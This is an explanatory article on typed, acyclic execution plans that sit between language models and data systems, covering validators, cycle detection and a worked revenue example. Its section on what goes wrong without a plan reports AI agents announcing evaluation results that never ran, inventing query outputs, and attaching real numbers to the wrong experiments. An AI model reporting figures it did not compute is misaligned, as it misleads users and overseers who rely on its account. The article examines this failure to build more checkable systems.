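# Auditable plans between language models and data systems: typed execution graphs, their checks and their limits

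## Why put a checkable plan between a language model and a database

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a request. Many organisations now let staff ask such a model questions about company data in ordinary words and get back a number, a name or a chart. An auditable plan adds a step in which the model writes out the computation, as a set of operations and the connections between them, before anything touches the data. Ordinary software then checks this plan, runs it and keeps a copy. A structured description that sits between the user's request and the code or query that runs is called an intermediate representation.

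A database table is a grid of rows and columns. In a table of customers, each row represents one customer and each column holds one fact about customers, such as their region. Every column has a data type, such as number, text or date, which determines what software can do with its values. For example, software can add up amounts but not names. A query is an instruction to the database to select, combine or summarise rows, and SQL is the standard language for writing queries. A join matches rows of one table with rows of another through a value they share, so that each payment appears beside the customer who made it, for example.

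### From question to answer

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes the usual way a language model answers a question from a database. The model receives the question and the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns. It writes a query in SQL, the database runs the query and returns rows, and the model turns those rows into a sentence for the user. Translating the question into SQL is called text-to-SQL. A data agent, a model that can take many such steps by itself, may also write programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, look at the results and try again.

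Models have become good at translating questions into database queries. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a widely used set of 547 test questions, has risen from 23.8% at the test's release to 96.7%. The paper also cites an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the reference queries published with Spider 2.0-Snow. Its own test, built at TextQL, a vendor of data agents, is much harder. It simulates a food delivery business with 235 tables and sets 210 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the 14 models tested, solved 34.8% of them. Even when a model's average score is high, someone who receives a number from it still needs a way to check that number.

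### What goes wrong without a plan

A language model can produce different analyses for the same question. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models the same data analysis task, for 480 attempts in all, and got differing estimates even from runs with identical settings. Kim and Ailamaki (2026), in *Confining Nondeterminism*, attribute such variation to agents lacking any definition of "the same request", so that they translate every question afresh. A user can rerun a stored plan without calling the model again.

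Users also cannot see what the system computed. Xu, Lin and Ma point out in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) that analysts often take the number without reading the SQL. The dangerous query for these users is one that runs and returns a plausible but wrong number, because they would notice if it failed. Dutta and Moharir give the example of an analyst who asks for the region with the highest average revenue per customer. The analyst sees only the name of a region, so they cannot tell whether the system added up revenue instead of averaging it, grouped customers by sales office instead of by their own region, or used the calendar quarter instead of the fiscal one.

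An agent's transcript is of limited help in checking its answer. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, observe that it mixes computed values with free-text interpretation, which makes it hard for a reader to separate what the data support from what the model inferred. They split answers into single claims and measured the share that the record could support. The share was 78.5% for an agent built on GPT-5.4 that worked in the ordinary step-by-step way, and 87.6% for their own system, which builds a graph linking each claim to its evidence. They designed both the measure and the system, and they trained their model specifically to produce such graphs, so the nine-point difference is a fair indication of what recorded links can add, but other graphs may not add as much.

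Finally, an agent may report a number that no execution produced. Kim and Ailamaki describe an agent that announces an accuracy of 94% when no evaluation ever ran. They argue that giving the agent tools does not solve this, because nothing ties the reported figure to what the tools returned. Their example is an illustration, but other researchers have observed agents and models inventing results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents test hypotheses on fixed datasets, and in some pilot runs the agents confidently reported results they had made up entirely. *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) found that older models sometimes wrote a query and then invented its result without waiting for the database. One model reported a user's identity number as 14 and declared the user verified, although the number in the database was 8. The rate of such inventions ranged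 from 0.09% for GPT-4o to 44.28% for DeepSeek-V3, but these figures reflect how those models were trained more than how models in use now behave.

AI agents may misplace real numbers more often than they invent them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of these misplaced numbers. A useful record must therefore tie each number to the operation that produced it, rather than only store the outputs.

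### The model as compiler

A compiler is a program that translates instructions from one language into another, usually from one that people write into one that a machine runs. Kim and Ailamaki argue that a language model should act only as a compiler, turning the request into a plan that software with no model in it then executes.

In the system described in *PlanCompiler* (2026), only one of the five components calls a language model. This planner receives the task and a registry, the fixed list of operations a plan may use. It returns a plan in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A validator, ordinary software that accepts or rejects plans by fixed rules, checks the plan before any code exists. An executor then runs what the validator has accepted. *TGMS* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for data that change over time. The model writes a small JSON plan in which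 each step calls one operation, and it may revise a rejected plan up to three times.

Both plans are directed graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by arrows called edges. In an execution graph, each node is an operation and each edge carries one operation's output to another. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no path along the edges leads back to where it began, because an operation that waits for its own output can never start. The graph is typed if every operation declares what kind of data it accepts and returns, which lets the validator detect a mismatch without running anything.

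In support of their proposal, Kim and Ailamaki point to the query optimiser, the part of a database that decides in what order to carry out the steps of a query. It relies on rules of thumb and can choose badly, but a bad choice only makes the query slower, since every order it can choose gives the same answer. The comparison only partly applies, because two plans that a language model might write for one question need not be equivalent. If the model writes the wrong one, the executor will compute a wrong answer. The arrangement can still exclude figures that were never computed, provided that the software takes the reported figure from the executor's output and not from the model's prose.

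When a single SQL query can answer the question, the query is largely a checkable plan already. A database rejects a query that names a missing column, and anyone can save the query's text and run it again. Kim and Ailamaki themselves class text-to-SQL as a "one-shot compiler". A separate plan is more useful when the work passes through several systems or languages, or when an organisation wants to restrict the model's operations more tightly than SQL does.

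### Database questions before language models

The idea of putting a structured description between a question and a database is much older than today's language models. Programs such as BASEBALL and LUNAR answered questions typed in English in the 1960s and 1970s, and many later systems relied on hand-written rules for a single subject area. In *NLI4DB*, a survey of such interfaces, Liu and Xu (2025) report that designers wanted an intermediate representation to express only the user's request to the database, to be unambiguous so that software could turn it into a query, and to be reusable so that developers would not have to start again with each new system.

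ATHENA (2016) used an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. It matched the words of a question to those concepts, wrote a query in an ontology query language, and then translated that query into SQL. IRNet (2019) used a neural network to produce SemQL, a tree-shaped language that resembles SQL but omits some of its clauses, including the one that groups rows. People seldom state such details in a question, and fixed rules could usually infer them afterwards, for instance from the columns the answer had to show.

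In these systems the intermediate representation existed mainly to make the translation succeed. Large language models removed that need, since they write SQL directly and accept questions that no rule-writer foresaw. But a rule-based translator gave the same output for the same question, and some refused questions they could not handle. PRECISE, a system from 2003, accepted only a defined subset of English and rejected the rest. A language model lacks that consistency and will nearly always produce a query. The reason to use an intermediate representation now is to have something to inspect after the model has translated the question.

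### A constructed example

The request is "Which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter?" It shortens the question in Dutta and Moharir, which also excludes trial accounts. The data are invented and small enough to work through by hand.

| Customer | Region | Status |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | North | active |
| N2 | North | active |
| S1 | South | active |
| S2 | South | active |

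| Customer | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 100 | last quarter |
| S1 | 80 | last quarter |
| S2 | 70 | last quarter |

Customer N2 has no rows in the revenue table. The execution graph has seven nodes and six edges:

```
load customers --> filter customers --+
                                      +--> join --> revenue per customer --> take top
load revenue ----> filter revenue ----+
```

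The two load nodes read the tables. "Filter customers" keeps the active customers, and "filter revenue" keeps the rows from last quarter. Neither filter depends on the other, so the executor may run them in either order. "Join" has two incoming edges and matches customers with revenue by customer number. For each region, "revenue per customer" divides total revenue by the number of distinct customers, so a customer with several revenue rows counts once. "Take top" returns the region with the highest figure. A practised analyst could write all this as one SQL query, but the graph gives each step its own name and output.

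### Four properties that a plan may or may not have

A plan can be "auditable" in several senses, and in practice it may be auditable in one sense but not another. The most basic sense is valid structure. The example has valid structure if all seven operations are in the registry, each receives the kind of data it expects, and the arrows form no cycle. The validator can check this before the executor reads any rows, and a graph that passes all the validator's checks is well-formed.

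Repeatability means that running the stored graph again on the stored version of the data should return the same region. This is a weaker requirement than having the model write the same graph twice, and software can meet it. Traceability means that a reviewer can start from the region named in the answer and follow the edges back to the rows behind it. This requires a trace, which is a stored record of the plan, its inputs, its queries and its outputs. A system could be repeatable without keeping a trace, but the reviewer would then get the same unexplained answer every time.

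The remaining property is fit, the match between the computation and what the user meant. If the planner had put "total revenue per region" in place of "revenue per customer", the graph would still have seven nodes and six edges, run identically every time and leave an equally complete trace, but it would not answer the user's question. Real systems have the same problem. In the dashboard tasks of Tomitsuka and colleagues, 66.9% of the data sources that met the structural requirements scored zero on their values.

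Dutta and Moharir call all of this trace integrity, which has seven conditions: a trace should be explicit, executable, schema-valid, operator-faithful, replayable, answer-consistent and auditable. Software can check most of these against the schema, the stored data or the record. Being operator-faithful, their term for preserving the computation the user intended, needs a different kind of check. They tested it by comparing each generated query with a reference query already written for the same question, but a system in daily use has no such reference. The wording of a request does not always make the intended computation clear either. For example, checks on types or cycles cannot decide whether N2, an active customer with no revenue rows, belongs in North's average.

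## What the model writes: typed operations, edges and parameters

The input to a planner has to describe the operations the planner can choose from. Each entry in *PlanCompiler*'s registry gives an operation's name, a short description, the types of data it accepts and returns, and its required parameters, which are settings such as the column to sort by. A planner that works on a particular database also needs that database's schema.

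*BatchDAG* (Walia, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about a company's meetings, deals and customers. The planner's prompt describes the data sources and each operation, including what the operation costs to run. Walia chose this prompt after two others worked badly. One listed every permitted pattern, but the model still wrote plans outside the list. The other gave five example plans, which the model copied even where they did not fit, producing twelve-step plans with needless queries.

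A long registry also makes the prompt long. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) used models to turn written rules for a contact centre into graphs of actions, such as raising a caller's priority. One model call picked the registry entries that a rule needed, and a second wrote a compact plan using only those entries. This cut the text processed per rule to about 56% of what a single large prompt needed. It also added a way to fail, because the second call cannot use an operation that the first missed.

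### The running example as a plan

For the question about revenue per active customer, suppose that the registry has five operations: load, filter, join, ratio and take_top. The model could then write this plan:

```json
{
  "nodes": [
    {"id": "customers", "op": "load",   "params": {"table": "customers"}},
    {"id": "active",    "op": "filter", "params": {"column": "status", "equals": "active"}},
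    {"id": "revenue",   "op": "load",   "params": {"table": "revenue"}},
    {"id": "quarter",   "op": "filter", "params": {"column": "period", "equals": "last quarter"}},
    {"id": "joined",    "op": "join",   "params": {"on": "customer", "how": "left"}},
    {"id": "average",   "op": "ratio",  "params": {"sum": "revenue", "per_distinct": "customer",

"group_by": "region"}},
    {"id": "top",       "op": "take_top", "params": {"by": "average", "rows": 1}}
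  ],
  "edges": [
    ["customers", "active"], ["revenue", "quarter"],
    ["active", "joined"],    ["quarter", "joined"],
    ["joined", "average"],   ["average", "top"]
  ]
}
```

Each node has an identifier, the name of an operation and its parameters. The order of the two edges into "joined" matters because the first supplies the left-hand table of the join.

The parameters hold much of the request's meaning. A "left" join keeps every active customer, including those without revenue, so customer N2 counts in North's average, whereas an "inner" join would drop N2. The request does not specify which join to use, so the planner had to pick one. In a real table with dates, the planner would also have to turn "last quarter" into a first and a last day.

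Default values can hide such choices. An early version of *PlanCompiler* sorted in ascending order unless the plan specified otherwise. When a task asked for descending order and the model left out the sort direction parameter, the program ran and returned rows in the wrong order. The developer then made the parameter required, so the validator now rejects a plan without it.

### From one fixed tool to free code

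The most restrictive designs let the model fill in only the parameters of a finished analysis. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, interviewed laboratory researchers about how they analyse their measurements and programmed each researcher's procedure as a tool. For measurements of the light that semiconductor films emit, the tool fixes the range of wavelengths to fit and the boundaries of each peak. The result is R = T(D, x), where T is the tool, D the data and x the parameters that the model supplies. The model can still pick the wrong tool or the wrong parameters, and users can get only the analyses that someone has built a tool for. In the running example, such a tool might take the quarter as its only parameter, and its programmer would already have decided how to treat N2.

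A structured request leaves more choices to the model. It relies on a semantic layer, which is a data team's description of a database in business terms. The layer records, for instance, which sales count as revenue. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) distinguishes layers that software compiles into SQL from layers that are documents for the model to read. If the layer is a document, correct use of its definitions depends on the model.

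*A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) uses the compiled kind. The model writes a JSON request with separate lists of metrics to compute, filters to apply and columns to group by. For the running example, it would name a metric for revenue per active customer, filter by quarter and group by region. Software would then find the tables, add the joins and write the SQL, but the model could still name the wrong metric.

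This format cannot express arbitrary nested queries or advanced calculations that compare a row with its neighbours. Kim and colleagues therefore have the model use these requests to find the correct column names and joins, then write the final SQL itself. Their software does not guarantee that final query, and recurring failures included mistakes in the part the model had written, such as wrong rounding or ranking.

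*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) restricts the model further. For each question, software searches the semantic layer and returns a list of options, and the model may select only from that list. It cannot name a table, a column or a join. In the insurance database Ai used, one table links people to policies both as holders and as selling agents. The model selects the relation by name, and software adds the matching condition to the SQL. The model may still select the agent relation when the user meant the holder.

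If the semantic layer lacks the relation a question needs, the system has to refuse. In three runs of each of 38 questions, Ai's system refused once and gave no wrong answers, while a model that wrote SQL directly gave 29 wrong answers. But Ai developed the compiler while looking at these questions, so the system may do worse on new ones. The model that wrote SQL also had no access to the semantic layer, so the test cannot separate the effect of restricting the model from the effect of giving it better information.

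When the plan is a graph over a closed registry, the model also decides which operations to combine and in what order. *PlanCompiler* has 25 node types, for work such as reading a file, filtering rows or storing a table. It has five data types: a file path, a table in memory, a database connection, a response from a web server, and a wildcard that matches anything. For each node, the compiler copies a function that a programmer wrote in advance and adds a line that calls it with the plan's parameters. The model therefore cannot invent an operation or misspell a function's name. However, all tables have the same type, whatever their columns, so grouping by the wrong column causes no type error.

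Iyer and colleagues measured which parts of such a plan go wrong, using 635 rules generated from templates. With their full system, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right set of actions for 99.8% of the rules, but got both the actions and all the parameters right for only 91.7%. Across all the models and designs they tested, 49.5% of the failures involved wrong ordering, meaning edges that pointed the wrong way. That share is approximate because they sorted the failures by keywords in another model's explanations. A closed registry does not prevent wrong parameters or wrong ordering.

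Shorter plans helped. When GPT-5.3-chat wrote the full graph directly, its accuracy on the conditions attached to actions fell from about 93% for the simplest rules to almost zero for rules with more than 15 condition-action pairs. With the selection step and a compact plan that software expanded, accuracy was still above 55% for rules with 13 to 15 pairs.

*GraphSeek* (Besta, Jarmocik and colleagues, 2026) applies typed operators to graph databases, which store things and the connections between them. The model calls an operator with arguments. Software checks the arguments against a schema, then translates the call into Cypher, a query language for graph databases. Some operators query the database, while others retrieve stored results, draw tables and charts, or give a sub-task to a separate model call.

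GraphSeek's model chooses each call after reading a summary of the previous result, so it can recover from mistakes. When asked which factory makes the module with the highest price, it searched for that exact price, found nothing because of rounding, and sorted the modules by price instead. But no complete plan exists when the first query runs, so a validator can check individual calls but not the whole graph. The model may also propose changes to the operators, and human approval is optional. A record of an analysis therefore has to include the version of each operator.

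Walia's system writes the whole graph first but allows free text inside it. A plan combines six types of step:

| Step type | What it does | Model calls when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| sql | queries a database | none |
| search | finds passages by meaning or keyword | none |
| transform | filters, joins, groups or sorts rows | none |
| compare | works out differences between results | none |
| fan_out | has a model analyse items such as meetings, in batches | one per batch |
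| analyze | has a model analyse the combined rows | one |

These steps can answer questions that SQL alone cannot, such as whether sales staff opened their meetings with good questions, which requires reading the transcripts. Before a fan_out step calls the model, the engine groups the rows by meeting. For 121 meetings with 5,824 transcript rows, this grouping took 25 model calls instead of 1,165, and the model received each meeting's transcript whole.

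A BatchDAG step can take its input from a column of an earlier step or from a left join of two earlier steps. It can also list several steps that it depends on, and the engine uses the first one that has data, so a reader of the plan cannot tell which rows the step will use.

The running example fits this format, and a single sql step could do all of it. A validator would then have almost no graph to check, because the join, the filters and the average would all be in one SQL string. In Walia's tests, one count was 128 instead of 108, probably because a filter in the generated SQL had the wrong boundary. In fan_out and analyze steps, the model can also misjudge a transcript even if the plan is right.

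Other designs specify even less in advance. In *Bridge the Last-Mile Gap to Semantic Analytics* (2026), the condition of a filter or join is an instruction in ordinary language, which a model interprets when the step runs. In *Agint*, Chivukula, Somasundaram and Somasundaram (2025) let each node begin as plain text and become code in stages, and the graph can run before all its nodes have reached the last stage. Software can check how plain-text nodes connect, but it cannot determine in advance what they will compute.

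Unrestricted code can express any analysis a programmer could write, and it leaves every choice to the model. In this setting, Cui and Alexander found that identical prompts led to different estimates. When GPT-4.1 wrote Python for the tasks in *PlanCompiler*, its errors included importing libraries that do not exist and changing table names between steps. *Text-to-Pipeline* (2025) points out that Python also offers several ways to write the same filter or grouping. A small language with fixed operations avoids that variation, and software can still translate it into Python or SQL.

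### What a small registry cannot express

A small registry prevents many errors but also excludes some legitimate requests. In *PlanCompiler*, each node can receive data from only one other node, and a plan can use each node type only once, so every plan is a single chain. The running example breaks both rules because it joins two inputs and uses load and filter twice each. The registry lists a join operation, but the software cannot yet run it.

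The model could get round these limits if both tables were already in one database file:

```json
{
  "nodes": ["SQLiteReader", "QueryEngine"],
  "edges": [["SQLiteReader", "QueryEngine"]],
  "parameters": {
    "SQLiteReader": {"db_path": "company.db"},
    "QueryEngine": {"query": "SELECT c.region, SUM(r.revenue) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer) ..."}
  }
}
```

This plan follows *PlanCompiler*'s format but omits two fields. One holds warnings, which the software ignores. The other, which was empty in all the reported tests, lets the model supply its own code for running the nodes. The plan would pass the validator because its two nodes have compatible types and all their required parameters. However, the whole computation is in the query field, and the validator does not examine that field's contents.

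In 13 of the 22 tasks that *PlanCompiler* failed, the model had used this field to write counts in SQL instead of using the registry's grouping operation. The counts may have been correct, but the tasks required a column named "count", which the grouping operation always produces and the SQL did not.

On the project page, *Deterministic Compilation for Structured LLM Workflows*, the developer explains that he left the field open on purpose because SQL can express so much and restricting it would have required a dedicated parser. He concludes that a model will move work into whatever part of a plan remains unrestricted. Thirteen tasks with one small planner model are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that designers need to know which fields are open.

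Free text can also help a model answer a question when typed operations have failed. GraphSeek lets the model write Cypher directly after several failed attempts. On one test question, a version without descriptions of the data and operators succeeded this way, while versions with the descriptions kept trying the operators. A system can keep a free-text field and mark every answer that used it, so reviewers know which queries to read in full.

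The choice also depends on whether people can anticipate the questions. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) contrasts metrics defined in advance, which cover only anticipated questions, with definitions that the model applies to each query, which cover any question in the field. Ai considers a full semantic layer worth building when definitions are stable, questions often involve risky joins, and a plausible wrong answer would have serious consequences. For questions outside the layer, a system can refuse, ask the user to clarify, or let the model write SQL.

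### When the output does not match the format

Models sometimes return plans that do not follow the required format. BatchDAG's planner often added fields that the system did not define, such as `output_mode` and `max_tokens`. Walia's software deletes unknown fields and runs the rest of the plan, so plans keep working when the model or prompt changes.

However, the software cannot distinguish a needless field from one that carries part of the request. Suppose the user wants to leave out trial accounts, and the planner adds `"exclude_trials": true` to a filter that has no such parameter. The software would delete the field and count the trial accounts without warning the user. Walia did encounter a related failure, in which the planner put formatting marks around its JSON, the software could not read it, and the system fell back to a one-step plan without reporting an error. Forcing the model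 to return plain JSON solved the problem.

The test software for *PlanCompiler* also changes plans before validation. If the list of edges is malformed or incomplete, or has an edge that points backwards, the software connects the nodes in the order the model listed them. That is a reasonable guess when every task is a single chain, but in the running example it would feed the active customers into the node that loads revenue.

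The alternative is to reject the plan. *HEPTAPOD* (2025), a system for particle physics, rejects any tool call whose arguments have the wrong type and returns a structured error. *SPIN* (2026), which plans industrial tasks, sends the planner a list of errors so that it can repair the plan. Ai's system starts a new conversation that contains only the reason for the refusal. It did this in 10 of 114 runs, and nine of those retries produced a query.

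Rejecting a plan that contains unknown fields is the safer default because it does not quietly change the request, though it requires an extra model call and sometimes means the system returns no answer. A system that deletes unknown fields should at least store the original plan beside the trimmed one, so that a reviewer can see what it removed.

### Extracting an intent and generating the workflow

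The model does not have to write the graph. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer system for the 1000 Genomes data, a public collection of human genetic variation. In the semantic layer, a model turns a research question into a structured intent, which names the populations, chromosomes and genomic regions to study. In the deterministic layer, ordinary software generates the graph from this intent. The knowledge layer contains documents called Skills, which experts write and the model consults. For example, one Skill gives GBR as the population code for "British".

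The user approves, corrects or rejects the proposed plan. Software then downloads the data, measures its size and the available processors, and generates the final graph with a suitable number of parallel jobs. The user also approves this graph before it runs. Balis and colleagues state that identical intents always give identical workflows, but the measurements must match too, since the generator uses them.

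They tested the extraction of intents on 150 questions and counted an answer as correct only if the populations, chromosomes and regions were all right:

| Model | No Skills | Vocabulary Skills only | All Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.4% | 70.7% | 62.0% |

Most of the gain came from the vocabulary documents, which list population codes and the positions of genomic regions. The smallest model did worse when it received the other documents as well. With all the Skills, every model was right on every question that used exact codes or common synonyms. When models had to infer genes from a phrase such as "breast cancer susceptibility", accuracy ranged from 63.3% to 86.7%. On questions with invalid terms, no model exceeded 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the questions, which may have favoured it, although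 a genomics specialist checked them.

The system also downloaded less data and used less computing time. With extraction instructions from the Skills, it downloaded 1.69 GB for six genomic regions instead of 21.6 GB, a 92% reduction. Questions about whole chromosomes don't get this reduction. For one region with only 136 rows, measuring the data before generating the graph cut the number of parallel jobs from 66 to one.

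Balis and colleagues ran three questions from start to finish with Gemini 2.0 Flash. All three intents were correct, no task failed, and the runs took between 10 and 145 minutes, including less than 15 seconds for the model's work. But the generator cannot correct a wrong intent, so it will build a well-formed graph even for the wrong gene. Each new field of research would also need its own generator and Skills.

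## Checks before execution: types, missing inputs and cycles

A validator can look up names, compare types and follow edges without opening a table or calling a model. The validator in *PlanCompiler* runs seven checks in a fixed order. It stops if the first check fails, because the other six only work if every node exists. The system rejects any plan that fails a check, and the compiler repeats all seven before it writes any code.

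### The seven checks

The first check looks up each node's operation in the registry. In the running example, it would reject a plan that called for "median per region", because nobody has programmed that operation. It accepts any operation in the registry, even one the request does not need.

The second check requires both ends of every edge to be nodes in the plan. A plan fails this check if the planner names a node "active" and then adds an edge from "active_customers". The check cannot detect an edge that the planner omitted.

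The third check compares the type an edge's source returns with the type its target accepts. In *PlanCompiler*'s benchmark, every plan the validator rejected failed this check, and these rejections caused the system to fail nine of the 300 tasks. In seven of the nine, the planner stored a table in a database, which returns an open connection, and then added an operation that expects the path of a database file. The check does not distinguish two values of the same type, such as the customer table and the revenue table.

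The fourth check rejects any graph with a cycle, using an algorithm explained below. It accepts any graph without a cycle, even if the steps are in a pointless order.

The fifth check requires each node in a multi-node plan to touch at least one edge, which excludes isolated operations. If the planner omits the edge from "filter revenue" to "join", the check still passes because the two revenue nodes share an edge with each other, even though neither contributes to the answer. *GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for plans that generate images, requiring every node to have a path to the final output.

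The sixth check requires every node except an entry point to have exactly one incoming edge. This prevents two tables from reaching a function that accepts one, but it also rules out the running example's join. A validator for branching graphs would need the required number of inputs for each operation: none for a load, one for a filter and two for a join. It would then catch the forgotten edge, because "join" would have one input instead of two. Counting inputs would still not distinguish the two tables, and a left join gives a different result if they are swapped. The edges in Bai and colleagues' plans lead to named inputs, so a reader can at least see which input each table goes to.

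The seventh check tests whether every required parameter is present, such as the direction of a sort. It does not test the value, so a filter's condition can be any text. Iyer and colleagues found that models omit more parameters when a rule is dense. The seventh check catches such an omission only if the registry marks the parameter as required. Bai and colleagues also reject parameters that an operation does not declare and values outside a permitted range, such as a search for more than five results. A range check would catch a request for 500 results but not a request for three when the user wanted five.

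### Finding a cycle

To find cycles, *PlanCompiler* uses an algorithm that Arthur Kahn published in 1962:

1. Count the incoming edges of every node.
2. Put all nodes with a count of zero in a queue.
3. Take the first node from the queue and add it to the execution order. For each edge that leaves it, lower the count of the node at the other end by one. If that count reaches zero, put the node in the queue.
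4. Repeat step 3 until the queue is empty.
5. If the order contains every node, the graph is acyclic. If any node is missing, the graph has a cycle.

The last step holds because every missing node depends on another missing node. The graph is finite, so following these dependencies backwards must eventually lead to a node already visited.

The algorithm takes each node from the queue at most once, and looks at each edge once to count it and at most once more to lower a count. Its running time is therefore O(V+E) for a graph with V nodes and E edges, so it grows at most in proportion to the total number of nodes and edges.

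In the running example, both load nodes start with a count of zero, "join" with two, and the other four nodes with one:

| Node taken | Count that changes | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| load customers | filter customers: 1 to 0 | load revenue, filter customers |
| load revenue | filter revenue: 1 to 0 | filter customers, filter revenue |
| filter customers | join: 2 to 1 | filter revenue |
| filter revenue | join: 1 to 0 | join |
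| join | revenue per customer: 1 to 0 | revenue per customer |
| revenue per customer | take top: 1 to 0 | take top |
| take top | none | empty |

All seven nodes appear in the first column, so the graph passes, and the executor can run them in that order. Other orders are also valid. For example, the executor could load and filter the revenue data before doing anything with the customer data.

Suppose the planner adds an edge from "revenue per customer" back to "filter customers". The count of "filter customers" now starts at two. Taking "load customers" from the queue lowers it to one, and it never reaches zero. "Load revenue" and "filter revenue" still leave the queue, which lowers the count of "join" to one, and then the queue is empty. Only three of the seven nodes have left it, so the validator rejects the graph.

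Three of the four nodes missing from the order form the cycle: "filter customers", "join" and "revenue per customer". The fourth, "take top", is missing because it depends on them, so a validator that lists all the missing nodes in its error message would name one too many. The validator can find the cycle by starting at any missing node and following inputs back through the other missing nodes until one repeats.

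### Requests that sound circular

A planner might draw such an edge for a sensible reason. Suppose the user asks which active customers brought in more than the average last quarter. The system has to filter customers by the average, but it needs the customers to compute the average. The plan avoids a cycle by using a second filter further down:

```
join --+--> average revenue --+
       |                      +--> keep above average
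       +----------------------+
```

The first filter still decides which customers count towards the average, and the new one selects from those customers. All the edges point forward. The registry needs a filter that accepts a number from another node, because the average is unknown when the planner writes the plan.

Some computations repeat. For example, an analyst might remove extreme values and recompute the average until no extreme values remain. A plan can include such a loop by putting it inside one node. One of Bai and colleagues' operations generates an image, checks it against a list and revises the instructions at most twice. The validator treats the whole operation as a single step, so the graph stays acyclic. The validator can check the limit on revisions, which is a parameter, but not what happens inside the loop.

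### What an acyclic graph guarantees

In an acyclic graph, the executor can always run each node after the nodes it depends on. It runs each node once, so the whole plan finishes if every operation does.

Without cycles, every result can also be traced back in a finite number of steps. A reviewer who starts at the region in the answer and follows edges backwards never meets the same node twice, so in a graph of seven nodes each path back ends after at most six steps. The longest path in the running example has four. If the graph had a cycle, a figure would depend on itself, and the reviewer could keep following edges for ever.

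A single operation may still fail, for instance because a database is offline, or it may never finish. One operation in *PlanCompiler*'s registry starts a web server and returns no result to the next node. The benchmark did not include it, but a plan containing it could pass all seven checks.

A plan can also pass the type and cycle checks with its operations in the wrong order. If the planner put "take top" before "revenue per customer", the executor would keep only the row with the highest revenue and then compute an average from that row alone. Neither check would catch the error, because both operations take and return a table and the graph has no cycle.

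### How often planners write invalid graphs

*PlanCompiler*'s benchmark is weak evidence of how often planners write cycles, because its test software rewired faulty edges before validation. Bai and colleagues provide better evidence. Their validator rejected 48 of 5,320 first plans (0.9%) from one model and 42 of 2,080 (2%) from an earlier version of it. In both groups, the most common error was a parameter that the operation did not have, and the second most common was a reference to a missing node. Cycles were no more common than missing nodes, which affected six plans in the larger group, so at most six of those plans, or about one in 900, had a cycle. However, these plans had fewer than five nodes on average, and the planner adapted each one from an example. Larger graphs for data analysis may contain more cycles.

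Two other papers report results for graphs that are not data plans. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) extracted graphs from models' written reasoning, and 95.3% of them passed every check, including the one for cycles. Almost all the repairs attached a step that had no support. *GRADE* (2026) found a higher rate of cycles, in 74 of 1,051 graphs (7%). But a program produced those graphs, and their edges connect whole agents, between which a loop can be deliberate.

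*OrchDAG* (Lu, Liu and Dong, 2025) does not report how often models produce graphs with cycles. It compares models' graphs of tool calls with a known correct graph, and the best model, GPT-4o, matched it exactly 24% of the time. A graph can differ from the correct one and still be well-formed, so the graphs that didn't match are not necessarily invalid. A model also generated the examples for the dataset, and only 60% of the training examples and 70% of the test examples passed rule checks on format, tool names and references. Software had already generated the shape of those graphs, so these failures don't show how often models produce cycles either.

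Formatting errors can be far more common, and their frequency varies widely between models. A plan in *SPIN* consists of four numbered lists, and each step may depend only on steps with lower numbers. This rule excludes cycles without Kahn's algorithm, because every cycle contains a step that depends on itself or a later step. Of the 141 plans each model wrote, 97.9% of Mistral Medium's passed, but only 2.1% of gpt-oss-120b's did. The most frequent errors were lists of different lengths, unknown agent names and numbers out of sequence. With *SPIN*'s validator and repair requests, Llama 4 Maverick's pass rate rose from 69.5% to 100%, but gpt-oss-120b's reached only 17%.

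*Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could produce workflows that a commercial platform could import. Between 13.9% and 80.2% of the workflows passed, depending on the model. Ordering violations were among the four most common errors, but in some cases the model may only have listed the steps of an acyclic graph in the wrong order. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b ended in an invalid plan even after one attempt at repair, compared with 4% with GPT-5 mini. These are not the strongest models now available, and the two studies define an invalid plan differently.

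On this evidence, cycles are rare in model-written plans, and wrong names, parameters and formats are much more common. Checking for cycles is still worthwhile because the same algorithm produces the execution order the compiler needs.

A detailed error message makes repair easier. Bai and colleagues gave their models the same invalid plans twice, with different error messages. One message reported only that the plan was invalid, while the other identified the broken rule, the node and the input, and included a repair hint. The detailed message raised the share of plans repaired at the first attempt from 69% to 93% for the earlier model and from 85% to 96% for the later one. Because there were so few invalid plans, these gains amount to ten plans and five plans, respectively.

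### When every table has the same type

*PlanCompiler* gives all tables the same type, "DataFrame". Suppose one step keeps only the customer and revenue columns, and the next groups the rows by region. The first step returns a DataFrame and the second accepts one, so the plan passes the type check, but the run fails because the region column is gone. The result is worse if the planner groups by a wrong column that exists, such as status, because the run then succeeds and returns figures the user didn't ask for.

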